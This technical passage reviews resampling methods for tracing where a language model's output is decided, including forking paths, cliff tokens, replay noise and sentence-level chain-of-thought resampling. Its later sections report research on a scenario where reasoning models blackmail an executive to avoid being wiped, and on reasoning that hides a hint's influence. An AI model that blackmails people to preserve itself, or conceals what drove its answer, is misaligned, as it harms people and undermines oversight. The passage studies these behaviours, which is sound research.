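Choosing the token with the highest z(v) + β·g(v) is equivalent to Gumbel-max sampling at temperature β, because dividing the sum by β gives z(v)/β + g(v) and doesn't change which token scores highest. A higher β is meant to keep the new text closer to the student's, but where the two texts have diverged, it may add more randomness than similarity.

The method also uses a shortcut to infer the noise. It requires only that the observed token's score exceed the largest logit, which avoids computing S. In the review example with β = 1, the shortcut would keep "The" with probability 0.67, above the maximum of 0.57 for any sampler with those probabilities. This bias towards the original does little harm when the goal is similarity, but it would distort an explanation of why a text came out as it did.

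For rewrites of school students' summaries, *Gumbel Machine* reports a similarity of 0.39 to the original and an agreement of 0.67 between the intended and estimated scores. A method that identifies and replaces individual words had a higher similarity (0.50) but an agreement of only 0.10. The recovered noise is evidently useful for rewriting, but it can't be the random draws that produced the student's text, because the student didn't write by sampling from a softmax.

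## Resampling from every token to find where the outcome was settled

Rerunning a text with the same noise gives one alternative version, which depends on how the sampler turns noise into tokens. Resampling avoids this dependence. A researcher cuts the text at some point, generates many continuations with fresh random draws and counts how often each outcome occurs. Doing this at every token shows how the outcome distribution changed as the text grew. In the review example, the probability of a positive review is 0.59 before the first word and 0.10 after "Sadly".

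### How Forking Paths Analysis works

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a token-by-token version called Forking Paths Analysis. They suspected that some texts contain single tokens which, if exchanged for another likely token, would lead to a very different outcome. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes one complete answer, the base path, by greedy decoding. The software records the probabilities of the likely tokens at every position.
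2. At each position, the software takes up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. It adds each one to the base path up to that point and samples 30 continuations.
3. A second language model reads the final answer from each continuation.
4. The software combines the answers into an outcome distribution for the position.

The last step weights each token w by its probability:

outcome distribution at position t = Σ p(w | base path before t) × outcome distribution after w

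For the first word of the review, this is the calculation that gave a positive rate of 0.59.

Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each continuation by its probability, which is questionable. Sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so the weighting counts their likelihood twice. If one text is twice as likely as another, it appears twice as often and each appearance counts double, so it gets four times the total weight. The probabilities of long texts also differ enormously, so one continuation can outweigh the other 29. Counting each continuation once avoids both problems.

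To find sudden changes, they reduced each outcome distribution to its distance from the distribution at the start. A change-point model then divided the series of distances into segments, fitted a straight line to each and estimated where the breaks were. They accepted a change point if the evidence favoured at least one break over none by nine to one. Using only this distance can hide a change. If a review starts with a 0.5 chance of being positive, a later fall in that chance from 0.9 to 0.1 leaves the distance unchanged.

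The change-point model follows only the base path, so it can miss an alternative token that would have changed the outcome. If "Sadly" had a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the chance of a positive review would start at 0.765 and rise to just 0.80 after "The", although "Sadly" would have cut it to 0.10. Bigelow and colleagues added a survival analysis, which estimates the chance of getting through the base path without sampling a token that would shift the outcome distribution by more than a set distance. The printed formula would make survival rise with length, presumably because of a misprint. The standard version multiplies the chances of avoiding such a token at each position, so even a 2% risk at each of 100 tokens reduces survival to 0.98^100, or 13%.

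### What it found in GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, using 30 examples from each of seven tasks. The survival rates use a distance threshold of 0.6, which corresponds to a change in probability of at least 0.42 when there are two possible outcomes.

| Task | Texts with a change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip: is the coin still heads up? | 0% | 0.20 |
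| LastLetter: join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA: multiple-choice maths | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k: maths with free answers | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA: questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze: a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the actress's name began with "Mia" in the base path. Nearly all continuations then ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Asking the model for its confidence at the end would not have revealed this shift, because by then it gave the wrong answer a probability near 100%.

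Other forking points were less obvious. In one maths problem, the distribution changed at two opening brackets that introduced information the answer didn't need. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Bigelow and colleagues give another example, a space in place of a colon. In stories, the distribution more often shifted gradually from one ending to the other.

They also checked whether forking points were simply improbable tokens and found almost no correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a change point. But the base paths were greedy, so they contained no unlucky draws, and testing those would require a sampled base path.

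### An exact account of luck

For a text that the model did sample, we can work out exactly how much each draw changed the chance of the outcome. Let V(t) be the probability of a positive review after t tokens. V(0) is 0.59, and for a finished review of T tokens, V(T) is 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Then

outcome − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(T) − V(T − 1)]

Every value between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The two-token reviews give four cases:

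| Review | Change at first token | Change at second token | Outcome − 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The good" | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| "The bad" | +0.21 | −0.80 | −0.59 |
| "Sadly good" | −0.49 | +0.90 | +0.41 |
| "Sadly bad" | −0.49 | −0.10 | −0.59 |

When a review opens with "Sadly" and still ends positive, the first draw lowered the chance of a positive ending and the second raised it by more. "The good" produces the same total change in two modest steps.

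Before a draw, V equals the average of its possible next values, weighted by the token probabilities, so its expected change is zero. For the first word, it is 0.7 × 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes a martingale as a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next step equal the current holdings.

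This property also makes it possible to divide up the variance. Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so the changes at different positions are uncorrelated and their average squares add up:

V(0) × [1 − V(0)] = sum over positions of the average squared change

The total variance is 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242. This is the within-prompt variance from the restaurant-review project, now divided among the draws. The first draw contributes 0.7 × 0.21² + 0.3 × 0.49² = 0.103, or about 43%, and the second contributes the other 57%. If the model wrote positive reviews 59% of the time after either opening, the first draw would contribute nothing.

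The same identity appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that when each action fully determines the next state, the final reward equals its initial expected value plus the sum of the "advantages" of the actions taken. An action's advantage is how much it raises the expected reward. The result applies to text because the current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) uses it for a language model's chance of solving a problem.

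Pan and Schölkopf's labels differ from the ones used here. They call the effect of the agent's own actions "skill" and reserve "luck" for randomness in the environment, such as a lottery drawing. If the sampler counts as part of the agent, drawing "Sadly" is skill, or a lack of it, and the text involves no luck. The measured effect of each draw is the same whether or not the sampler counts as part of the model, so we can't use it to decide that question.

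*TPPO* (2026) derives another version from Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence:

odds after token = odds before × P(token | positive outcome) / P(token | negative outcome)

"Sadly" opens 5% of positive reviews and 66% of negative ones. Multiplying the original odds of a positive review, 0.59 to 0.41, by 0.05/0.66 gives odds of about 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.10. A token changes the odds only if it is more frequent in texts with one outcome than in texts with the other. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the log-odds of a finished review are infinite, so probabilities are easier to use for complete texts.

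### Luck in the text, not in a mechanism

The identity holds for any text, but the changes count as luck only if the sampler drew the tokens, and greedy decoding makes no draws. In the review example, the greedy path is "The good", and the chance of a positive review rises from 0.59 to 0.80 to 1. These increases are not luck, because greedy decoding produces the same review every time. The HotpotQA answer was also decoded greedily, so "Mia" was not an unlucky draw. The fall at "Mia" shows how much that name would matter if the model had sampled from that point.

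The account also does not identify a mechanism in the network. The fall of 0.49 at "Sadly" depends on the probabilities the network computes for every later token, and many different networks could produce the same fall. One might store a negative verdict as soon as it processes "Sadly", while another might attend to that word each time it generates an adjective. Researchers need patching or a similar intervention to find out which mechanism a network uses, and they can use resampling to choose where in the text to intervene.

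### Changes too large to be real

The accounting also limits how much a likely token can change the outcome. If a token has probability q, the average that defines V gives

V before − V after = (1 − q) × (average V after the other tokens − V after)

The expression in brackets can't exceed 1, so the fall can't exceed 1 − q. A token with a probability of 99% can lower the chance of an outcome by at most one percentage point, because the chance before the token already included almost all of its effect.

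This limit casts doubt on a finding by Ko, Lee and colleagues in *Cliff Tokens* (2026). They sampled one answer to each of 230 maths problems from each of seven models, then generated 64 continuations at every token. They called a token a "cliff" if the share of correct continuations fell there by more than 0.1 plus a margin for estimation error, which required a fall of at least 0.18. They found 709 cliffs and classed between 9% and 48% of them, depending on the model, as "deterministic", meaning the model gave the token a probability of about 99% or more. A real fall of 0.18 is impossible at such a token if the continuations come from the same distribution.

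Estimation error is the most likely explanation. If the true chance of success stays at 0.5, two estimates from 64 continuations each will differ enough to look like a cliff about 3 times in 1,000. Ko and colleagues ran this test at every token, so a 500-token answer could have one or two false cliffs. Most answers don't stay near 0.5 throughout, but the 709 cliffs came from 1,610 answers, so even a modest rate of false alarms would matter. Ko and colleagues also report that deterministic cliffs make up a larger share of the cliffs in larger models, and conclude that errors in those models come less from sampling. But larger models might instead have fewer real cliffs, which would also increase the share of false ones.

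Some of the other cliffs are real. Ko and colleagues generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each failed answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of school maths problems, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% of those from after it. These continuations played no part in finding the cliffs, so this gap is much better evidence that some cliffs are real than the original falls are.

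About a third of the answers that contained a cliff still ended correctly. In one of them, the estimated chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, though neither token was where the model made its arithmetic mistake. The estimate recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

The accounting raises a similar problem for the CoinFlip result. Bigelow and colleagues describe the outcome as mostly certain from the start, yet mean survival was only 0.20. When the base answer is nearly certain, alternative tokens can only lower its probability. If there were an 80% chance of drawing a token that lowers it by at least 0.42, the probability would have risen by at least 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.34 along the base path, so it couldn't have been near 1 at the start. The weighting that lets one continuation outweigh the rest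 may have inflated the risk.

### How many continuations are enough?

Resampling takes a lot of compute because every position needs its own continuations, and each continuation runs to the end of the text. For a 100-token answer with 30 continuations per position, continuations average about 50 tokens, so the total is about 150,000 tokens before adding any alternatives. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens per base path, and Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours on high-end graphics processors.

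The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a search for "pivotal tokens" that takes less computation than resampling from every token. In one example, a maths solution became likely to succeed after a "fortunate" draw of the word "negative", but a later token put it at risk again. The search compares the chance of success at the start and end of a passage. If the two differ enough, it splits the passage and repeats the process, down to single tokens. This works well if the chance moves mostly in one direction, but it can miss a fall and a recovery that cancel out within the same passage.

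In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied how to get reliable curves from fewer continuations. Zur had also run the restaurant-review project. Silico, an autonomous language-model agent, did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The team generated 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. They resampled at every token for Llama 3 8B Instruct. For a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to write out long reasoning, they resampled at every sentence, an approach the next section covers. The reference curves used 200 continuations per alternative token at each position, or 1,000 for two of the questions.

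If the true probability of an outcome is p, the standard error of its share among S independent continuations is

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/S]

For a positive rate of 0.59, the standard error is 0.09 with 30 continuations, 0.035 with 200 and 0.016 with 1,000. The difference between the estimated rates at two neighbouring positions has a standard error of about 0.13 with 30 continuations each, so a jump of 0.1 from one token to the next could easily occur by chance even if the underlying rate is the same.

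In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues compared curves from separate batches of continuations to check whether real error follows this formula. They measured the gap between two curves as half the sum of the absolute differences between their outcome probabilities. On a graph with logarithmic axes, error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√S has a slope of −0.5, and the measured slopes ranged from −0.46 to −0.49. With larger samples, most of the small fluctuations disappeared, leaving flat or slowly drifting curves with occasional sharp changes.

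### Smoothing the curves

Neighbouring positions in the flat stretches have nearly the same outcome distribution, so they can share data and fewer continuations are needed. *Forking Fast* first uses change-point detection to divide the base path into segments. It then estimates the distribution at each position from the answers there and at neighbouring positions in the same segment, giving closer neighbours more weight. Keeping the segments separate prevents the averaging from turning a sharp fall into a gradual slope. To choose settings such as the width of the averaging, it tests how well each choice predicts held-out answers.

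The table shows how many times more continuations the unsmoothed estimates would need to be equally accurate.

| Continuations | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek's model, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

These gains are averages over all positions, most of which are far from any fork. Smoothing still helped near forks where the distribution changed by at least 0.10, but it gave no advantage where the change was at least 0.15 and was slightly worse than the raw counts where it was at least 0.20. Because smoothing helps least where the outcome is decided, someone looking for the deciding token could use a smoothed curve to find likely places and then generate many more continuations there.

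Skipping tokens also makes the estimates less accurate near forks. With 30 continuations per position, the error in those regions was 0.067 when the group sampled every fourth token, 0.094 for every eighth and 0.159 for every sixteenth, which was too sparse to effectively detect the fork. The intervals around the smoothed estimates were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but did so only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop the method.

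### Chaotic or smooth?

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues described the changes in GPT-3.5's outcome distribution as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggested. *Forking Fast* attributes most of this noise to small samples. Its evidence about the small fluctuations is stronger because it shows them shrinking at the predicted rate, whereas the earlier study had only 30 continuations per alternative. Bigelow and colleagues had themselves reported a high rate of false change points in quiet texts and tried to reduce it by adjusting the change-point model.

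Some large forks, however, remained even with 1,000 continuations. Nobody has rerun the GPT-3.5 texts with larger samples, so the percentages in the earlier table may be too high or too low. *Forking Fast* also covers only multiple-choice questions and short continuations (up to 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek's model), and the results for the 2024 stories differed from those for the questions.

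The way luck adds up also limits how smooth the curves of sampled texts can be. In a 100-token review that starts at 0.59, the average squared changes must add up to 0.242, so the typical change is about 0.05 per token. If most changes are smaller, a few must be larger. A single fall of 0.49 contributes as much as 600 changes of 0.02, so long flat stretches with a few sharp forks are a natural way to reach the total. Both studies used greedy base paths, which don't have to follow this rule, so curves along sampled texts would be a better guide to how luck accumulates.

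Bigelow and colleagues also suggested predicting forks from the model's activations, which could avoid much of the sampling. A later section covers this approach.

### When the same prefix gives different results

Most resampling experiments assume that giving the model the same prefix again puts it back in the same state. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested this for credit estimates, which measure how much a token helped or hurt the final answer:

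credit = share correct after the original token − share correct after the alternative

The tests used school maths problems and three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. Matteson chose positions where the two most likely tokens had similar probabilities, and in most tests generated 4, 8 or 16 continuations for each token. He estimated every credit three times with identical random seeds. For the first two estimates, he resumed from the stored internal state, the attention data the software had saved while generating the original text. For the third, he cleared this data and fed the prefix to the model as a new prompt, which is the usual practice.

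Matteson measured disagreement by how often an estimate changed between positive, zero and negative. The two exact replays disagreed with each other on 9% to 23% of estimates, depending on the model and settings. The re-fed version disagreed with the first exact replay on 34% to 49%, which was 14 to 28 percentage points higher than the rate between the exact replays in the same setting. These figures exclude positions where all three estimates were zero. When Matteson counted only positions where the first estimate was non-zero, the difference was 7 to 21 points.

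The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In a format with eight significant binary digits, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, since 257 doesn't fit. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore still gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Inference software changes the order of sums depending on how many requests it handles together and whether it processes a prefix all at once or one token at a time. Re-feeding changes both, and even exact replays can run in slightly different batches.

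Small differences in the logits matter when a draw falls close to the border between two tokens. If the draw u is 0.7001 and rounding moves the border from 0.7000 to 0.7002, the sampler picks "The" instead of "Sadly", and every later token can change. When Matteson had the models continue greedily for 32 tokens, the re-fed version diverged from the first exact replay at 23% of positions in the main test, compared with 8% for the second exact replay.

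Most disagreements were changes to or from zero, which happen easily with only four continuations per token, because one changed answer shifts the credit by 0.25. At most 6.2% of estimates switched between positive and negative. The errors showed no clear bias in either direction, so they should have little effect on averages over many tokens.

Choosing individual tokens is less reliable. Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction and measured the overlap between selections as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. Overlap with the first exact replay was 0.63 to 0.96 for the second exact replay and 0.34 to 0.90 after re-feeding. A token that looks decisive in one run may therefore not be selected in the next.

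The most complete remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever else it is processing. In a test on one model and ten problems, such "batch-invariant" routines, which build on work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, made all three estimates identical at all 395 positions tested. The routines do slow the software down. Resuming from the stored state also helps but doesn't eliminate disagreement. Matteson, who develops a tool for saving such states, recommends using the batch-invariant routines first and running the exact replay twice to measure how much results still vary.

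The study included only one re-fed run, so it can't show how much re-fed estimates vary between runs. It also tested only one version of the software on one type of graphics processor.

Replay noise is a smaller concern than estimation error in Forking Paths Analysis. The method samples fresh continuations, so it matters little if rounding replaces one with another, as long as the probabilities stay nearly the same. Replay noise is a greater concern for the reruns in the previous section, where the researcher attributes every difference between two texts to an edit. A researcher who changes "soup" to "beer" and gets a new ending should rerun the unedited text and check that it comes back word for word before attributing the new ending to the edit.

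## Resampling a chain of reasoning sentence by sentence

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so resampling at every token takes a lot of compute. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) resamples only at the breaks between sentences. Its maths traces, from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, averaged 4,208 tokens but only 144 sentences. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to blackmail and hiring decisions, where sentences are a natural unit because they often state reasons. For example, one can test whether writing "My primary goal is survival" makes a model more likely to blackmail someone.

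### What a single trace leaves out

A finished trace contains only one continuation after each sentence, so it doesn't show what the model would have concluded if it had written something else. Correlations across many traces can mislead too. In the hiring study, 99% of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

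Some earlier studies interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method with a question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first assumes 20, four for each of the five digits. At sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer, 19, rises sharply. Forced answers at that point don't show the rise, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. Across 20 traces, calculations looked most important with forced answers, whereas plans and expressions of doubt looked more important with full resampling.

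### Counterfactual importance

To measure the effect of a sentence S, the software generates 100 continuations that keep S and 100 that start just before it. Each of the latter opens with a new sentence, T. Since T often repeats S in other words, the measure uses only the continuations in which T has a different meaning:

importance(S) = KL( outcomes after T, where T differs from S ‖ outcomes after S )

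In the review example, we can treat the opening word as a sentence. The chance of a positive review is 0.1 after "Sadly" and 0.8 after the only alternative, which gives "Sadly" an importance of 1.36. Without the filter, 30% of the resampled openings would be "Sadly" again, and its importance would drop to 0.72.

Counterfactual importance doesn't measure the effect of chance. A sentence that the model almost always writes can have high counterfactual importance without explaining why one trace ended differently from another. If "Sadly" had a probability of 0.99, for example, drawing it would lower the chance of a positive review by only 0.007, but its counterfactual importance would still be 1.36.

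The filter uses an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector. T counts as different from S if the cosine similarity of their vectors (how closely they point the same way) is below the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences, which was 0.8 in *Thought Anchors*. A median puts half the pairs on each side regardless of how many differ in meaning. "It has 20 bits" and "It has 19 bits" could easily count as the same sentence, although the difference decides the answer. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when few replacements (say, fewer than ten) pass the filter.

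### When the content comes back

Removing a sentence may achieve little if the model makes the same point a few lines later. Macar and colleagues define resilience as the number of times the content survives removal:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and generate a new continuation.
2. Find the new sentence most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity is above the threshold, add one to the score, cut the text at the matching sentence and repeat.
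4. Stop when nothing matches or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

If the content came back with the same probability r each time, and there were no limit, the average score would be r/(1 − r). An average of 1 would mean that the content returns half the time, and an average of 4 that it returns 80% of the time. Sentences near the start of a trace have an advantage because their continuations are longer, which gives more chances for a match.

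A stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations from which the content has disappeared completely:

importance++(S) = KL( outcomes when neither T nor any later sentence resembles S ‖ outcomes after S )

### The blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues adapted a scenario from Anthropic researchers in which the model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that only Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, can prevent this. Other emails reveal that Johnson is having an affair.

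The team collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A language model sorted the sentences into categories such as self-preservation, identifying leverage and making plans. The team used another prompt to sort the final responses into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, with scores of about 1 to 4. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points if two outcomes were equally likely. Plans scored higher on this stricter measure, but ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for all the categories. *Thought Branches* concludes in the abstract of its 2026 conference version that self-preservation sentences are "not a meaningful driver of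 blackmail".

### Testing the blackmail result

The reported effects are smaller than estimation error alone would normally produce. Two batches of 100 continuations with the same even odds of blackmail will differ by chance, with an average KL divergence of about 0.01. An average of 0.001 to 0.003 therefore suggests that the outcome was nearly certain at most of these sentences, or that Macar and colleagues pooled or smoothed the counts in a way they don't describe. If the outcome was nearly certain, no sentence could have changed it much. Bogdan and colleagues left out sentences that came after a model settled on one answer in more than 98% of continuations, but Macar and colleagues don't mention such a cut-off for blackmail.

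Resampling only traces that ended in blackmail still gives a fair estimate for each sentence, because the new continuations can end in any outcome. But these traces should contain more than their share of sentences that pushed towards blackmail, just as the first word of the positive reviews in the running example raises the average chance of a positive ending from 0.59 to 0.76. This makes a near-zero effect for self-preservation more striking. However, the traces may also become certain to end in blackmail early on, which would hide the effect of later sentences. Resampling traces that ended peacefully would help to show which explanation is right.

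Another problem with the stricter measure is that it selects continuations by what happens after the intervention. Suppose half of all continuations end in blackmail whether or not the model writes a particular planning sentence, and 90% of the blackmail continuations state a similar plan later, while none of the continuations without blackmail do. Out of 100 continuations, 55 never state the plan, and only 5 of those end in blackmail. The blackmail rate would seem to fall from 50% to 9%, giving the original sentence an importance of 0.39 even though removing it had no effect.

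Repeated cutting reduces this bias because the model samples again each time the plan returns. But traces in which the plan survives every attempt to remove it are still excluded. Resilient content also leaves fewer usable continuations, which raises the estimated divergence even when the content has no effect. With two outcomes and only ten continuations on one side, estimation error alone gives an average divergence of about 0.055. Macar and colleagues don't report how many continuations passed the filter, so these two biases could explain part of the high importance of plans.

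Both biases would usually make self-preservation look more important, so they don't explain its low score. The labels don't explain it either. The labelling prompt gives self-preservation priority over the other categories, even for plans that emphasize survival, so any influential plans that ended up in this group should have raised its average.

The conclusion about the model's motive is much less secure. Every continuation still includes the emails about the wipe, and these could lead a model that tends to resist shutdown to blackmail even if no sentence in its reasoning states that motive. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their result isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation, because text and internal representations may diverge. They still find it informative, since a model facing a complex problem may need to write down its goals to reason about them. Inserting self-preservation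 sentences also barely changed the blackmail rate, though the rate may have had little room to rise. Removing the wipe from the emails and comparing the blackmail rates would test the motive more directly.

### Inserting a sentence and waiting for one

Many earlier studies edited the chain of thought by hand. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, for example, Lanham, Chen and colleagues added mistakes to the text or paraphrased it. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the new text at that point. As an on-policy alternative, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and keep those that express the desired meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

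They compared the two approaches at five influential positions in each trace. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences from the same model's other traces barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences changed them much more, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. Results at random positions were similar.

A language model also judged whether the text just after the insertion changed course. The table leaves out cases in which that text acknowledged the inserted sentence but continued with the same plan.

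| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: plan changed | Blackmail: no effect | Maths: plan changed | Maths: no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 26.1% | 49.9% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other trace | 62.0% | 27.6% | 48.6% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 67.4% | 11.4% | 55.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, so the difference in final outcomes must come mostly from what happened later. In maths, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context.

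Context may also explain part of the on-policy advantage. A typical handwritten sentence is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could appear almost anywhere. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", targets a specific weak point, because the model had just speculated about who might have Johnson's passcode. Resampling can also supply a sentence expressing doubt only where the model sometimes expresses doubt, and the model may be easier to divert at those points. The team had an agent choose inserted sentences using their log-probabilities, and these were still less effective than resampled ones. A high probability therefore isn't enough, but the test doesn't separate the effect of a sentence's origin from the effect of how well its content fits.

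von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models usually recover from edits to their reasoning. They made seven kinds of change to the reasoning of nine models, including false facts, random characters and unrelated Wikipedia text, and sampled eight continuations from each edited trace. Most models still solved nearly all the problems. They often responded with "Wait" or a similar expression of doubt, even when the inserted step was correct. This fits the explanation that Macar and colleagues give in slides from March 2026, where they suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction and the model then ignores or overwrites it.

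Recovery was easier in this study than in the blackmail scenario. The study included only problems that all the models had solved, and a model can work out the answer again from the question, whereas a decision about blackmail has no correct answer to return to. The main score also counted a model as robust if at least five of eight continuations were right, so it would not show a fall in accuracy from 100% to 63%. Recovery also required extra text, and the Wikipedia passages more than doubled the length of the reasoning in six of the nine models.

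Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although it was supposed to preserve the meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. After the edit, 7.6% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in unedited reasoning, and seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces. This is a problem for any measure that treats sentences with similar meanings as interchangeable. Replacing "Wait, is it 20?" with "It is 20" might change the outcome even if their embeddings are similar.

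### Transplanting reasoning from a hinted prompt

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study influences the model never mentions. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", when B was wrong. They selected 40 problems where the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each problem, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

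They then removed the hint from the prompt, added the first sentence of the trace and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning produced with the hint. The team describes the hint's effect as a series of small nudges to which facts the model recalls and when it reconsiders. They think this is more accurate than calling the reasoning a single lie or a justification invented afterwards.

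The rise alone is weak evidence for this, because every trace ended in the hinted answer. When texts are chosen because they reach an answer, the probability of that answer rises on average along them even without a hint, as it does along the positive reviews. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an independent follow-up, found duplicate questions in the released data, which left 38 distinct ones. On 28 of these, the original model's rate of choosing the hinted answer rose from 0.30 with no transplanted text to 0.99 with the whole trace.

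The follow-up gave two smaller models the same traces, along with traces in which the original model had reached the correct answer without a hint. The table shows how often each smaller model chose the answer that the transplanted reasoning supported.

| Small model | Reasoning | No text | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | Hinted | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct | 0.33 | 0.91 |
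| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Hinted | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Correct | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Correct reasoning influenced the models about as strongly as hinted reasoning. The transplants therefore show that written reasoning makes a model more likely to reach the conclusion it supports, but not that hinted reasoning has an unusually strong effect. A better comparison would use unhinted traces in which the original model happened to reach the same wrong answer. If their curves rose just as gradually, we could infer little about hints from the shape.

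The gradual rise is evidence against a single faulty step causing the error. But the model could still have chosen its answer before it started writing, a possibility the next section examines using activations. Reasoning written to support that answer could also persuade a model, sentence by sentence, even if it hasn't seen the hint. Macar and colleagues reply that more than 80% of the time, hints don't change the answer, which suggests that the model doesn't simply adopt the hinted answer and defend it. But they chose problems where the hint had an effect, so that rate may not apply to those problems.

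### Résumés and many short tests

For hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues reversed the allocation of effort. Instead of resampling a few traces heavily, they generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name, and sampled only one new continuation from each sentence. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which its answers varied, each with four names that suggested different combinations of gender and ethnicity. They grouped similar sentences into clusters and computed

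effect(cluster) = average over its sentences of [ P(yes) after the sentence − P(yes) before it ]

This is the same change in probability used to measure luck in the previous section, but averaged over similar sentences. A single continuation gives almost no information about one sentence, but averaging over a cluster of many sentences reduces the error. The traces weren't chosen by their outcome, which avoids the main selection problem of the blackmail study.

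"But the question is whether to interview" was among the most favourable sentences, raising the rate of yes answers by up to 4.9 percentage points. It may do this by making clear that the decision is only about an interview, not a job offer. Noting that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points on one résumé.

Some effects are harder to interpret. Macar and colleagues describe talk of overqualification as discouraging, and "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate on one résumé by 2.7 points. Yet "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about one point on four of the eight résumés. The formula compares each sentence with what the model was likely to write at that point, so a mildly negative sentence can have a positive effect if the likely alternatives were worse. The sign of an effect also doesn't show whether a human recruiter would take the sentence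 as praise.

The team then compared traces for stereotypically Black female and White male names. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for whichever group had the higher interview rate, but the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between the groups on average, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Because the regression didn't use resampling, this percentage could include the contribution of sentences that merely announced a decision already made, such as "Therefore, the answer is no", which predicts rejection without causing it.

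### From sentences to activations

In their slides, Macar and colleagues suggest thinking of sentences as replacing intermediate activations. The analogy works in one respect, since activation patching and resampling both change an intermediate step and measure what follows. But measuring the effect of a sentence, like measuring that of a single token, doesn't show which attention heads or layers are responsible.

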